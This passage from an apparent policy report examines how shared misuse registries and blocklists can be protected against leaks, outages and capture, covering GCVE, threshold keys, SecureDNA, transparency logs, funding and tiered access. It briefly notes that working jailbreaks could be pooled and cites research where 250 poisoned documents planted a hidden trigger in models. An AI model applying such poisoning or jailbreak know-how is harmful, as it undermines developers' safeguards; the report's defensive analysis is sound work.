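A registry of suspected misuse would be worth stealing. It might contain people's email addresses or payment details alongside accusations against them. If it held the unreviewed flags from the base-rate example, a leak would expose 1,090 people as suspected criminals, about 1,000 of them innocent. It might also contain wordings that still get past some models' safeguards. Attackers could look up their own accounts to learn who had noticed them, and finding no entry would be almost as useful.

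A secret Australian blocklist leaked in March 2009. The Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA) kept a list of web addresses banned mostly for child abuse and sexual violence, and supplied it to makers of optional filtering software. Wikileaks published about 2,400 addresses that it said were the list. They included the websites of a kennel, a school-cafeteria consultancy and a dentist's office (Gelineau, 2009, *Australian Internet 'blacklist' prompts concern*).

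ACMA replied that its own list had held only about 1,000 addresses on the same date, though it acknowledged that the two lists overlapped. Electronic Frontiers Australia's *Leaked government blacklist confirms worst fears* noted signs that the leaked file combined ACMA's list with sites that a filter company had chosen, so some of the embarrassing entries may have been the company's and not the government's. This is a more likely explanation for the difference in size than the one in Computerworld's *Australia's Web blacklist leaked*, which was that the government had understated how much it banned.

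The dentist's entry apparently came from ACMA. A manager at the practice learned of the listing from a newspaper reporter, and said that the authority had confirmed it but hadn't explained it. More than a year earlier, someone had hacked the site and briefly redirected visitors to an adult website. The practice had changed provider and had no trouble since. The entry may well have been correct for a few days, but an expiry date or a routine review would probably have removed it long before the leak.

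The owner of the cafeteria consultancy also contacted ACMA, which said that her site wasn't on its list. She had no way to check, so she didn't know whether to believe this. The leak helped people like the dentist discover errors that secrecy had hidden, but it also gave anyone looking for child abuse material a list of sites to try.

Computerworld reported that the list came from a filter operator, which would make the source a subscriber. Every organisation with a full copy of a list could leak it. If each of 200 subscribers has an independent 1% chance of leaking its copy in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%. With six subscribers, it is about 6%. These figures are illustrative too, but admitting many small companies does increase the risk of a leak.

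The surest protection is to hold less, since nobody can steal an entry that the operator has deleted or a name that it never collected. Hashing the email addresses would help only a little, because a thief could hash millions of known addresses and look for matches. Hashing them with a secret key prevents this, as long as the thief doesn't also get the key. The operator could also keep the registry on its own servers and answer questions about one account at a time. A dishonest subscriber could then copy only the entries it had asked about, but honest subscribers would have no saved copy of the registry.

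## Copies, independent lists and divided control

If subscribers keep their own copies of a list, a leak becomes more likely but an outage does much less harm. Subscribers can also compare several independent lists, or an operator can share control of one list with other organisations. These remedies work against different failures, so a company that picks the wrong one may still be exposed to the failure it wanted to guard against.

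### Caches, mirrors and escrow

A *cache* is a copy of the list that a subscriber keeps for its own checks. A *mirror* is a full copy that another organisation offers to many subscribers. *Escrow* means depositing the list, and anything else a successor would need, with a third party that releases them only after an agreed event, such as the operator's bankruptcy.

Caches and mirrors work well during an outage but become outdated if the original list shuts down. During the CVE funding scare, the security executive Matt Tait told KrebsOnSecurity that the catalogue would "rapidly fall out of date and stop being useful". Copies of abuse-image lists become outdated more slowly. NCMEC had shared more than 9.8 million hashes as of 2024, according to Lexipol, a company that trains police. A copy made then would have lacked about a fifth of the hashes on the list at the end of 2025.

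Escrow can help a successor resume adding entries, but only if the deposit contains what the successor needs. For Perspective API, that would be the model and the instructions for labelling its training data. Most CVE records are already public, so a successor would mainly need other organisations to accept its numbers, which no deposit can guarantee. With abuse images, the original files could go only to another body with the legal right to hold them. Someone should rebuild the service from the deposit once a year as a test. Otherwise a missing password might go unnoticed until after the operator's staff have left.

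Copies also reproduce errors. OpenPGP is a standard for encrypting email, and its users publish their encryption keys on public servers so that strangers can write to them securely. Many of these servers belong to the SKS network and copy each other's updates, so users lose little if one server fails. In 2019, attackers added so many signatures to some people's keys that common software could not use them. The servers copied the damaged keys to each other.

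*Design of a Modern Keyserver Network* (Gallagher, 2025) explains that the network's original software could not handle these poisoned keys or requests to delete a key. The network has since moved away from that software. A web domain that directed users to the servers also closed, because passing traffic to strangers' servers was legally risky. The many servers had therefore depended on one program and one popular domain. According to pgpkeys.eu's *The SKS keyserver network*, a public list now tracks the servers' software versions and jurisdictions, which would help someone judge whether one event could disable many of them.

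A subscriber can protect its cache by keeping several dated versions and testing each update before using it. For example, it could run the new version against 10,000 ordinary pictures and reject the update if the number of matches jumps. The subscriber needs to receive removals as much as additions, because if its updates stop in March, it will keep blocking a harmless video that the operator takes off the list in April.

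### GCVE and the EU's vulnerability database

Unlike a copy, an independent list can keep adding entries after the main one closes. Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, CIRCL, operates GCVE, the most decentralised alternative to CVE. CIRCL announced GCVE on April 16, 2025, the day MITRE's contract was due to expire.

Each organisation that joins GCVE gets its own number and can then issue identifiers without asking anyone. The vulnerability database VulDB has the number 100, so its entry VDB-305076 is also GCVE-100-305076, according to VulDB's *Global CVE Allocation System*. Two organisations can't issue the same identifier by accident because their numbers differ. GCVE reserves the number 0 for existing CVE entries, so CVE-2014-0160 (Heartbleed) becomes GCVE-0-2014-0160.

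*GCVE* (Dulaunoy, 2026) describes a system in which a subscriber's software downloads a signed directory of the participating organisations and checks the signature. The subscriber chooses which organisations to trust, and the software fetches records directly from each of them and links those that concern the same flaw. The other organisations' servers still work if one fails, and if a website that combines the records closes, another can rebuild the collection from the same directory. CIRCL's own combined database, which opened in January 2026, draws on more than 25 sources.

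The directory is still a shared dependency, though it is a small file and much easier to copy than a whole database. CIRCL also maintains the main software, and VulDB names only the EU and CIRCL as GCVE's funders. GCVE has therefore decentralised who can issue numbers more than who runs the system. If CIRCL closed, subscribers with a saved directory could keep fetching records from existing publishers, but someone would have to take over the directory before new publishers could join.

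The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, runs a more conventional alternative, the European Union Vulnerability Database. It gives flaws its own numbers and shows the matching CVE number where one exists. The database would probably keep running if CVE shut down, but it would lose an important source because it draws heavily on CVE's records.

#### Duplicates and conflicts

The same flaw can now have a CVE number, an EU number and one or more GCVE numbers. A company whose two security scanners use different numbers might count one flaw twice, or mark it as fixed under one number while it stays open under another.

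GCVE also lets several organisations publish different records about one flaw, such as a correction, a fix or a vendor's statement that its product isn't affected. Dulaunoy considers this a strength because informed observers disagree. One may have confirmed that attackers are using a flaw, while another only suspects it. But a company faced with conflicting records still has to decide whether to install a patch immediately, and Dulaunoy lists better guidance on conflicts and duplicates as future work.

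Participants can publish careless or malicious records too. GCVE expects participants to explain how they work and leaves subscribers to choose whom to trust. This suits a large security team better than a school with one technician, who will probably accept the software's default sources. If thousands of subscribers do the same, the software's maker in effect chooses for all of them.

Some experts prefer a single catalogue. Nicholas Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, told CyberScoop that fragmentation would destroy almost all of a catalogue's usefulness, and that governments were the most likely cause. The Eclipse Foundation's *We All Depend on Open Source* also warns against rival regional catalogues, but objects just as strongly to a single repository controlled by one country. The foundation, which supports open-source software projects, prefers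 *federation*, in which independent operators follow shared practices and exchange data. It compares this to radio, where each country licenses its own users but all countries share a treaty and a register of frequencies.

The two positions are closer than they look, because several organisations could publish records as long as they all used one public table showing which numbers refer to the same flaw. Federation is harder for secret data, such as the unfixed flaws the foundation wrote about or jailbreaks that still work. Every operator with a full copy could leak it, so each might hold only its own cases and share them when needed.

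### How many lists should agree before a company blocks something?

A company that subscribes to several blocklists has to decide how many must flag an item before the company blocks it. Suppose lists A, B and C each wrongly flag 1% of harmless items and miss 20% of harmful ones, and their errors are independent.

If the company blocks whatever appears on any list, it wrongly flags 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%, of harmless items and misses only 0.2³, or 0.8%, of harmful ones. If it waits for two lists to agree, the calculation is slightly longer:

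- False flags: 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03%
- Misses: 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4%

The table also shows what happens if list B simply copies list A.

| Rule | False flags, independent lists | Misses, independent lists | False flags, B copies A | Misses, B copies A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One list alone | 1% | 20% | 1% | 20% |
| Any one of three | 3% | 0.8% | 2% | 4% |
| Any two of three | 0.03% | 10.4% | 1% | 20% |
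| All three | 0.0001% | 48.8% | 0.01% | 36% |

When the lists are independent, the two-of-three rule gives fewer false flags and fewer misses than a single list. But if B copies A, the two always agree, so C never changes the result, and the company pays for three lists to get the same results as A alone. If all three copy one another, every rule gives 1% false flags and 20% misses.

Partial copying also makes the two-of-three rule much less reliable. If a shared source caused just a tenth of each list's false flags, the rule would wrongly flag about 0.12% of harmless items, four times as many as with independent lists.

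A subscriber can check for copying by comparing the lists' mistakes. If lists A and B are independent, only about 1 in 100 of A's false flags should also appear on B. If 30 in 100 do, the lists probably share a source, or some items are hard for everyone to judge. Either way, the subscriber should give the lists' agreement less weight.

The best rule depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose a platform receives a million uploads, 100 of them harmful. Blocking every upload flagged by any list catches 99 of the harmful ones but also stops nearly 30,000 harmless ones. The two-of-three rule catches about 90 and stops about 300 harmless uploads, while requiring all three lists to agree catches only 51 and stops about one. A platform with enough reviewers might have them check every upload flagged by any list, and hide those flagged by at least two until a reviewer has seen them.

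Hotlines can apply similar reasoning within one organisation. *Gold Standard or Gold-Plated?* (Rottier, van Eeten and Zannettou, 2026) studies the triple verification of child abuse images. National hotlines evaluate millions of reports a year, so the extra checks take a lot of staff time. If the reviewers have the same training or can see each other's decisions, the checks catch fewer mistakes than three independent opinions would.

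### Dividing a key among several holders

Some data is too sensitive to give to three operators. The alternative is to keep one list but divide control over it with a *threshold scheme*, in which at least *t* of the *n* key holders must take part in an action.

The usual method, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, hides the key in a curve. For a scheme that needs two holders, the curve is a straight line, and the key is the height at which the line crosses the vertical axis. Each holder gets one point on the line. Any two points are enough to draw the line and find the key, but a single point fits lines that cross the axis at every possible height, so one holder learns nothing. A scheme that needs three holders uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine. In general, the curve is

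*f*(*x*) = *k* + *a*₁*x* + … + *a*ₜ₋₁*x*ᵗ⁻¹

where *k* is the key, the other coefficients are random, and holder number *i* receives the value *f*(*i*).

Misusing the key takes *t* holders, while stopping the service takes *n* − *t* + 1, since the remaining holders are then too few. With five holders, the choices are:

| Holders needed to use the key | Holders who must collude to misuse it | Holders who must refuse to stop the service |
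|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 of 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 |

A 3-of-5 scheme keeps working with two holders offline, and an attacker who breaks into two of them still can't use the key. If each holder is offline 1% of the time and their failures are independent, at least three are offline at once for about five minutes a year. If each has an independent 5% chance of a break-in over some period, the chance that attackers get into at least three is about 0.12%. Both figures would be much higher if all five holders used the same cloud company or were subject to the same government.

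An operator could use such a scheme to require three of five organisations to sign each update to a blocklist. A government that wanted to add an opposition video would then have to persuade or deceive three of them. Urgent entries would be harder to handle, because three organisations would need staff on call at night. For these, the operator could let one organisation add an entry that lapses after 24 hours unless two others confirm it.

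### SecureDNA

SecureDNA uses a threshold scheme to screen orders for custom-made DNA. DNA manufacturers use the free service, which a Swiss foundation launched in late 2022, to check whether an order contains part of a dangerous virus or toxin. Customers don't want to reveal their orders, which may be trade secrets, and publishing everything SecureDNA looks for would help people evade it.

Ordinary hashes of short DNA sequences are as easy to guess as hashes of email addresses, so SecureDNA adds a secret key *k* that no single server is supposed to hold. Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2024), in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, describe the procedure:

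1. The manufacturer's software cuts the order into short overlapping pieces, such as sequences of 30 or 42 DNA letters, and converts each piece *s* into a number *M*(*s*).
2. It disguises the number by raising it to a random power *β*, which gives *M*(*s*)ᵝ, and sends the result to several key servers.
3. Each server applies its share of the key. The software combines the answers into *M*(*s*)ᵝᵏ without anyone reconstructing *k*.
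4. The software removes *β* and sends *M*(*s*)ᵏ to a database that stores the dangerous sequences in the same form. The database reports any match.

The key servers receive only disguised numbers, and the database can't turn the numbers it receives back into DNA. With a single key server, an attacker who broke in would get the whole key, and an outage would stop screening everywhere. Baum and colleagues give the example of a 3-of-5 scheme that replaces the servers' shares about every two weeks, so an attacker would have to break into three servers before the next replacement to get the key.

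#### How divided is the control in practice?

When researchers examined SecureDNA, its control was less divided than in this design. The 2024 prototype had three key servers, all on machines that SecureDNA operated. This setup could protect the key from a hacker who got into one machine, but not from a decision by SecureDNA or a court order against it.

Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*, found a more basic weakness. SecureDNA generated the key centrally before dividing it, "creating a single point of failure". Anyone who controlled that step could have kept a copy of the whole key, so dividing it afterwards would not have helped. SecureDNA's team said a future update would fix this. The system also didn't replace the shares regularly, though the team said it could create a new key and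 rebuild the database instead.

The foundation also distributes the software and issues the certificates that all the others depend on. Sherman and colleagues don't report how many key servers the live service uses or how many must take part, so their analysis doesn't show how many would have to collude.

Sherman and colleagues also showed that one malicious key server could get around part of the protection without stealing the key. If a manufacturer connected to it, the server could pose as that manufacturer and use the manufacturer's query allowance to probe the secret list. The researchers built a working attack but rated the risk as low, partly because SecureDNA monitors for unusual activity. SecureDNA fixed the flaw in its next version with about five lines of code.

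Dividing the key also doesn't protect the rest of the service from an outage. The prototype had only one database server, and if it had failed, screening would have stopped even with every key server working. Copying SecureDNA's database would be safer than copying most lists, because a thief couldn't read the entries without the key. The database also gives each manufacturer a signed, dated statement of the version it used, which would make an outdated copy easier to spot.

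#### Could a misuse registry work the same way?

With this method, a company could check whether a new customer was in a misuse registry without revealing the customer's email address. Anyone who stole the registry would have to query the key servers to test known addresses against it.

The method finds only exact matches, so it wouldn't suit jailbreaks. SecureDNA works around this limit by adding likely mutations of dangerous sequences to its database in advance, and a registry could likewise add different spellings of an email address.

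Strong secrecy also makes errors harder to find. Baum and colleagues designed SecureDNA so that nobody has to know the complete list of hazards. In a registry of people, someone must be able to see why each person is listed, or appeals can't be answered properly.

### Transparency logs and public verification

Threshold schemes make secret changes harder to carry out, and a *transparency log* makes them easier to detect. Web browsers already rely on such logs to expose certificates issued by mistake or fraud.

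A log's operator hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains. The operator signs and publishes this final hash, which would change if anyone altered an old entry. To prove that an entry is in the log, the operator needs to reveal only a few of the other hashes. For a list the size of NCMEC's, with 12.1 million entries, 24 hashes would be enough. A similar short proof shows that today's log contains everything in yesterday's, in the same order.

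An operator could still show different logs to different people, for example by adding an entry only to the version that subscribers in one country receive. Subscribers can catch this by comparing the final hashes of their logs, but only if they do so regularly. A log for a secret list can record a hash of each entry combined with a random number, instead of the entry itself, so that outsiders can see when the list changed but not what was added.

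If GIFCT kept such a log, it could prove that a member added a hash on Tuesday and that nobody had changed the entry since. The log wouldn't show whether the hash came from a recruitment video or a news report. It also couldn't reveal harmful videos that members should have added but didn't.

Apple's plan to scan users' photos led to proposals for broader checks. In 2021 the company announced that it would compare photos bound for iCloud with hashes of known abuse material, and that its staff would review the images if an account had enough matches. Boston University's *The Broken Promise of Apple’s Announced Forbidden-photo Reporting System* (2021) objected mainly that neither users' devices nor the public could verify what the system was looking for. Apple later dropped the plan.

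Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer (2023), in *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching*, developed three cryptographic checks for systems like Apple's:

- **Outside approval:** the operator can prove that particular groups have approved the list.
- **Proof of absence:** the operator can prove that a particular lawful file isn't on the list.
- **Delayed notice:** users eventually learn if the system wrongly matched one of their files.

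Proof of absence would help against capture. An opposition party could ask for proof that its campaign video wasn't on a terrorism list, and a refusal would be suspicious. But the proof covers only files someone thinks to ask about. Outside approval is only as reliable as the groups that give it, and for abuse images those groups would need legal access to the originals. If hotlines in two countries had to approve the list, a government would at least have to influence both.

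Scheffler and colleagues describe their methods as practical and efficient, but acknowledge that technology alone can't fully settle whether people should trust a list or the system that uses it. Their public code seems to have remained a research prototype. As of January 2025, the open-source software index Ecosyste.ms showed no changes to it since December 2022.

### Cost, speed and secrecy

Advanced cryptography can be cheap to run. SecureDNA's prototype could screen 10 billion DNA letters a year with about $8,000 of computing, and it checked a typical order faster than most web pages load. The cryptography was much slower than the search, with the key servers handling about 4,400 letters a second and the database 41,500 per disk. Staff usually cost much more than computers, so a second independent list, which needs its own investigators and reviewers, is probably the most expensive remedy.

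| Remedy | Most useful against | Weak against | Cost and speed | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cache or mirror | Outages | Wrong entries, long closures | Cheap and fast | Each full copy can leak |
| Escrow | Closure | Short outages, wrong entries | Cheap to maintain, slow to restart | One more organisation holds the data |
| Independent lists | Withdrawal, one list's errors | Shared sources | Expensive, but checks can run at the same time | More operators hold sensitive data |
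| Threshold scheme | Capture of one key holder | Errors that the holders approve | Moderate cost, some delay | Strong if the holders are independent |
| Transparency log | Secret changes | Wrong entries that nobody hides | Cheap, but someone must monitor it | Good if entries are sealed |

Combining remedies often works better than spending more on one. For example, a small platform could keep daily copies of the list from the past week and ask the operator to publish a log. The copies would let it keep using the list during an outage, and the log would help it notice if it had received a different list from everyone else. Neither would correct a wrong entry, so the platform would still need a person to review matches.

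### What AI developers use today

AI developers can already use some of these remedies. They can keep copies of hash lists, run downloaded safety classifiers and save the reports they receive through the Frontier Model Forum. They can also get hashes from more than one source, such as NCMEC and the Internet Watch Foundation, but there is no obvious alternative to the Forum's exchange.

No AI developer appears to have announced a rule requiring two companies to flag an account before others act. The Forum's public descriptions of its exchange don't mention escrow, a threshold scheme or a transparency log, though its members may have private arrangements. SecureDNA screens DNA orders and doesn't hold records of AI misuse, though it could stop someone from ordering a dangerous sequence they got from a chatbot.

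The Forum could add escrow and a log of sealed entries without changing how its members share reports. A threshold scheme for looking up accounts would be a much larger project, worth the effort only if the exchange began to carry users' identities.

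## Funding, oversight and access rules

Copies, second lists and divided keys cost money and need someone in charge. A company that relies on a shared list therefore needs to know who pays the operator, who can overrule it and who can join. The answers depend partly on what kind of organisation runs the list.

### Four kinds of operator

Google's subsidiary Jigsaw ran Perspective API by itself and could close the service or replace its model without anyone else's agreement. Jigsaw also decided who could use the service, and Hartmann and colleagues describe its criteria for accepting applicants as opaque.

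Six AI companies share control of the Frontier Model Forum. If one left, the forum's information exchange could continue with less money and fewer reports. But all six are in the same business, so they might all favour a rule that disadvantaged new competitors.

A government agency has public money and legal powers, but its priorities can change after an election. In July 2026 the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that coordinates fixes for software flaws found by AI models. The Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon manage it under an executive order, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, so a later president could end it with another order. The Straits Times reported that the order also gave the National Security Agency a role in setting up the clearinghouse. That agency breaks into foreign computers as well as protecting American ones, so it might sometimes prefer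 that a flaw stay unfixed. There is no public evidence that it has interfered with fixes.

Outsiders can't easily tell who is missing from Gold Eagle. Officials would describe the participants only as "open-source software partners and American critical infrastructure companies" (Gold, 2026, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*).

MLCommons, which runs the AILuminate test, is probably the most independent of the four. Its working group on AI risk includes academics and civil society groups as well as companies. But companies also sit on its board, and its US tax status, 501(c)(6), is for business leagues, not charities.

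| Operator | Who can end the service | Who could bend it | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single company: Jigsaw | Jigsaw or Google | Jigsaw, by retraining the model | Applicants it turned down |
| Industry association: Frontier Model Forum | The member companies together | Members with a shared commercial interest | Small developers, and larger non-members such as xAI |
| Government agency: Gold Eagle | The president, or Congress through the budget | The agencies that run it | Probably most foreign companies |
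| Independent non-profit: MLCommons | Its board or its main funders | Companies on its board | Outsiders who want to check its confidential prompts |

An operator's rules and sources of funding matter more to its independence than its legal form. MITRE is a non-profit, but the CVE catalogue it runs nearly shut down because it depended on one government contract.

### Five requirements drawn from Perspective

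After studying Perspective's closure, Hartmann and colleagues set out five governance requirements for any replacement. They wrote these for a toxicity classifier, but most would also suit a shared list. Secrecy makes some of them much harder to meet.

| Requirement | What the operator should do | Difficulty for a secret list |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Keep the tool open source, free of any one vendor and separate from what it evaluates | The companies that see the most misuse also sell the models |
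| Transparency | Let outsiders audit the model, its training data and its labelling rules | Entries may be illegal to view or useful to attackers |
| Legitimacy | Define the harm together with the people affected, and record where they disagree | Those people may not know the list exists |
| Accountability | Audit continuously, and publish the findings and the changes that followed | Auditors need evidence that contributors may have deleted |
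| Sustainability | Spread the funding so that no single funder's exit ends the service | Few organisations have both the money and no stake in the entries |

These requirements are based on one service's failures, and nobody has yet built a successor to test them on. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge this and haven't estimated what a successor would cost. They also note that the legitimacy requirement assumes people disagree about the harm, so it fits a terrorism list better than a list of child abuse images, where there is little to negotiate.

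Openness can also conflict with privacy. To explain a classifier's biases, researchers would like to know who labelled its training data and what those people believe, but publishing that information could expose the labellers. The conflict would be worse for a misuse registry, because its entries are accusations.

### Several funders and a reserve

The sustainability requirement is easy to express in numbers. Suppose an operator has saved enough to run for *R* years with no income, and a funder that pays a share *s* of its budget leaves. The operator can then keep up its full service for

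*R* / *s* years

while it looks for more money. With half a year's savings and a single funder, it has six months. If five funders pay equal shares and one leaves, it has two and a half years.

The funders also need to be of different kinds. If all five were AI companies and a slump made three of them leave at once, the same savings would last only ten months. A mix of companies, governments and foundations would be safer, although each may attach its own conditions, which take staff time to meet.

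Most of the evidence for spreading funding comes from services that got into trouble while relying on a single funder, such as Perspective and CVE. It doesn't show that anyone has found a good alternative. Hartmann and colleagues say no durable funding model exists for this kind of work. Research grants usually end long before a tool stops needing maintenance.

### Notice periods and handovers

Subscribers could ask for a contract that guarantees, for example, twelve months' notice of closure and requires the operator to hand over the entries, software, written rules and domain name to a successor. They should negotiate this when they join, because an operator that has decided to close has little reason to agree to it. Users of a free service have little bargaining power even when they join, so a funder may have to require these terms.

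A notice period also depends on money, because an operator with two months' savings can't keep a promise to run for another twelve months. The promise also wouldn't stop a government from ordering the service offline.

The best example of a working handover is Meta's transfer of Dynabench to MLCommons in 2022. On Dynabench, people write questions meant to fool AI models, which researchers can use to build harder tests. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Perspective had no such handover. They want three academic associations, for computational linguistics, computing and communication research, to set up a permanent working group with its own funding. Such a group could take over other tools that companies retire.

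Dynabench was fairly easy to transfer because its owner was willing to give it up, its users could cope with a pause, and test questions are legal to hold and contain no accusations against anyone. A misuse registry's contributors, however, might have agreed to share personal data with only one operator for one purpose. They would need a chance to withdraw entries before a transfer, and the new operator would have to accept the same limits on use. Dynabench's successful transfer shows that a company can hand over a tool without destroying it, but it is weak evidence that the same would work for a registry.

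### Votes and audits

Founders who hold most of the votes can change an operator's rules without anyone else's consent, as they could on GIFCT's five-seat board if a simple majority is enough. A nine-seat board of three founders, three members elected by subscribers and three outsiders could prevent this if rule changes required six votes. The founders couldn't pass or block a change on their own, since blocking one would take four votes.

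Limiting the founders' votes works only if they don't supply most of the money, because otherwise they could threaten to stop paying. There is little direct evidence that such limits improve decisions, and GIFCT's elected seats are too new to provide much.

Auditors can check decisions against published criteria, and rejected applicants can use the criteria as grounds for complaint. Audits of the entries can start with a random sample. If an auditor checks 3,000 entries and finds no errors, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of the list's entries are wrong. In a database the size of GIFCT's, with 2.4 million hashes, up to 2,400 entries could still be wrong.

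Random samples are also very unlikely to find sabotage. If someone had planted ten entries among those 2.4 million, a sample of 3,000 would have about a 1.2% chance of including even one. Auditors should therefore also choose some entries deliberately, such as everything a contributor added in the week before an election. Hartmann and colleagues think outside audits of classifiers have become practical because newer methods need fewer queries. They see governance as the remaining obstacle, since someone has to give the auditors access and respond to what they find.

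### Independent appeals

An audit may never check the entry that led to someone losing their account, so that person needs an appeals body independent of both the operator and the contributor. The body would need the power to see the evidence, order a correction and make the operator tell every subscriber about it. The EU bodies that hear users' disputes with online platforms can't impose a binding settlement, so a shared registry would need a body with stronger powers.

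An outside appeals body's workload looks manageable if people have to appeal to the company first. About 356,000 of the appeals to Anthropic in the first half of 2026 didn't get a ban overturned. If 1% of those had gone on to the outside body and each had taken two hours (both figures are guesses), the work would have taken about 7,100 hours, or eight full-time staff for those six months. Cases about biology or hacking could take much longer, and would need reviewers whom companies trusted with dangerous details.

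No AI exchange appears to have such a body. The Frontier Model Forum's exchange may not need one if members share only methods and technical flaws, but it would need one once they began sharing the names of banned users.

### Legal protection for sharing

Companies also share less when they think sharing could harm them. The Frontier Model Forum says that an exchange quickly loses value if members fear penalties, lawsuits or a loss of competitive advantage. The Forum has an interest in legal protection for its members, but people in other industries report the same problem. The US Department of Homeland Security used to run a council in which companies could discuss incidents with protection from some legal risks. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* reports that the council's replacement, ANCHOR-CI, lacks that protection.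 Errol Weiss, the chief security officer of Health-ISAC, which shares threat information among health organisations, said industry leaders had relied on the protection to speak candidly.

Congress has kept the main American law on sharing information about cyber threats in force through short extensions since it lapsed in 2025. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reported in November 2026 that the law was due to expire again in December. FDD (2026), a Washington national security think tank, has urged Congress to renew it for the long term. A long-term renewal seems right for any information exchange that takes a year to negotiate, as the Forum's did.

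Even a permanent renewal might not cover everything AI developers want to share. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, warn that existing antitrust protections may not extend to information about attacks on machine learning, such as data poisoning. They want the government to say explicitly that such reports aren't "competitively sensitive business information".

Any legal protection should cover only the act of sharing. If it also covered how recipients used the information, a person wrongly banned by five companies might have nobody to sue, and a lawsuit may be the only way to find out where the entry came from.

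### Who gets access

Even a well-governed registry doesn't help developers who can't access it. Small developers need shared data because they see few attacks themselves. Open-weight projects, which let anyone download their models, need it early because they can't fix copies already downloaded. But an open-weight project may be a loose group of volunteers with no company to sign a confidentiality agreement. Foreign companies may face export controls or distrust, although attackers can use their models just as easily. Researchers need the data to find errors that members have missed or would prefer not to publicise.

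Admitting all of them would make a leak more likely, and an attacker could register a small AI company just to read the reports.

*Tiered access* is the usual compromise. In the earlier example of 200 subscribers, each with a 1% yearly chance of leaking its copy, giving the most dangerous material to only 20 of them would cut the chance of a leak from 87% to about 18%. An AI exchange might use tiers like these:

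| Who | What they could see |
|---|---|
| Anyone | Membership criteria, totals, audit results |
| Registered developers and researchers | Hashes, classifiers, general descriptions of attacks |
| Vetted organisations with secure storage | Working jailbreaks, samples of poisoned data |
| Nobody in full | Account identities, which members could check only one at a time |

Several projects already separate information in this way or propose to. Hartmann and colleagues' archive of Perspective scores contains record numbers but not the texts. Researchers who want to read the texts have to get each data set from its original source, under that source's rules. This limits the spread of abusive language, but some of the texts may no longer be available. Banerjee and Aarne propose that the government classify the results of simulated attacks on AI companies and share only anonymised lessons among participating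 companies.

Tiered access can leave small developers seriously exposed during an attack. If large developers learn of a jailbreak on Monday and small ones get a general description two weeks later, attackers can use the jailbreak against the small ones in the meantime. The description may also be too vague to help. A classifier trained on the secret examples would protect small developers sooner, but attackers could probe it to work out what it had learned to detect.

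Someone also has to decide who belongs in which tier. If the existing top-tier members decide, they can keep a competitor one tier down and cite security as the reason. The Forum's brief calls for the designers of an exchange to identify in advance which organisations need which kinds of information. Publishing those rules, and letting someone outside the membership hear complaints about them, would make such exclusion harder. These measures wouldn't help a volunteer project that can't afford secure storage, so a funder might have to pay for it.

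### The proposed AI sharing centre

On July 23, 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for an AI information sharing and analysis centre (AI-ISAC), which could widen access. Many American industries have an ISAC that collects threat reports from its members and sends out warnings. The Department of Homeland Security would lead the AI-ISAC, with help from the government's AI testing centre and the National Cyber Director's office.

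The plan was to share information about AI threats across critical infrastructure, such as banks and power companies. Banerjee and Aarne point out that this leaves out the companies that build the most advanced models. In June 2026 they proposed adding OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, the large cloud companies, and four security and intelligence agencies. Under their proposal, the government would tell developers about foreign hackers and unfixed flaws, and developers would report new kinds of attack.

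The main concern is tampering with models. In research by Anthropic, just 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in models of several sizes. Developers gather much of their training data from the same public websites, so one poisoned dataset could affect several companies. The first company to notice could warn the others before they train on it.

Their proposal would bring in xAI, which the Forum's exchange lacks. But it names no small or foreign developer, and involving intelligence agencies could deter some companies. The exchange currently depends only on companies, but under the proposal it would also depend on a government, which could withdraw its support.

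The centre's prospects are unclear. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, said that discussions with industry were continuing and that he didn't know when they would finish (Nextgov, *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*, 2026). There has been no public sign since then that the centre has opened. As of November, CISA was not on the White House's AI task force, and experts told Geller that the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA (*As the White House touts its AI task force*, 2026). The task force has discussed national standards for how AI developers report incidents and share cybersecurity information, so some of the centre's work may be done elsewhere. Gold Eagle already handles software flaws, but not jailbreaks or poisoned data.

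A lack of interest among specialists doesn't explain the delay. Gekker and colleagues consulted experts who ranked better sharing of threats and incidents second in importance among AI security priorities and sixth for cost-effectiveness.

### The companies' own standards body

AI companies are planning their own standards body. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American organisation to test advanced models before release. According to Scripps News' *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, Hassabis wanted industry to pay for it, the government to oversee it and independent experts to staff it. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American brokerage firms.

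Anthropic, OpenAI and Google then held talks on the idea. By late September they planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The group is provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026) explains in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration.

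That change removes an important safeguard from the original. FINRA answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal regulator that can overturn its disciplinary decisions. Without an equivalent, an AI developer that disagreed with the new authority might have to go to court or accept the decision. The authority's enforcement powers aren't settled, so it isn't clear how much it would need an appeals body, if at all.

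The authority would reportedly set standards for reporting safety incidents and certify outside auditors, so it could influence what companies record and who checks them. It isn't meant to run a blocklist. Auditors might hesitate to criticise the companies behind the body that certifies them.

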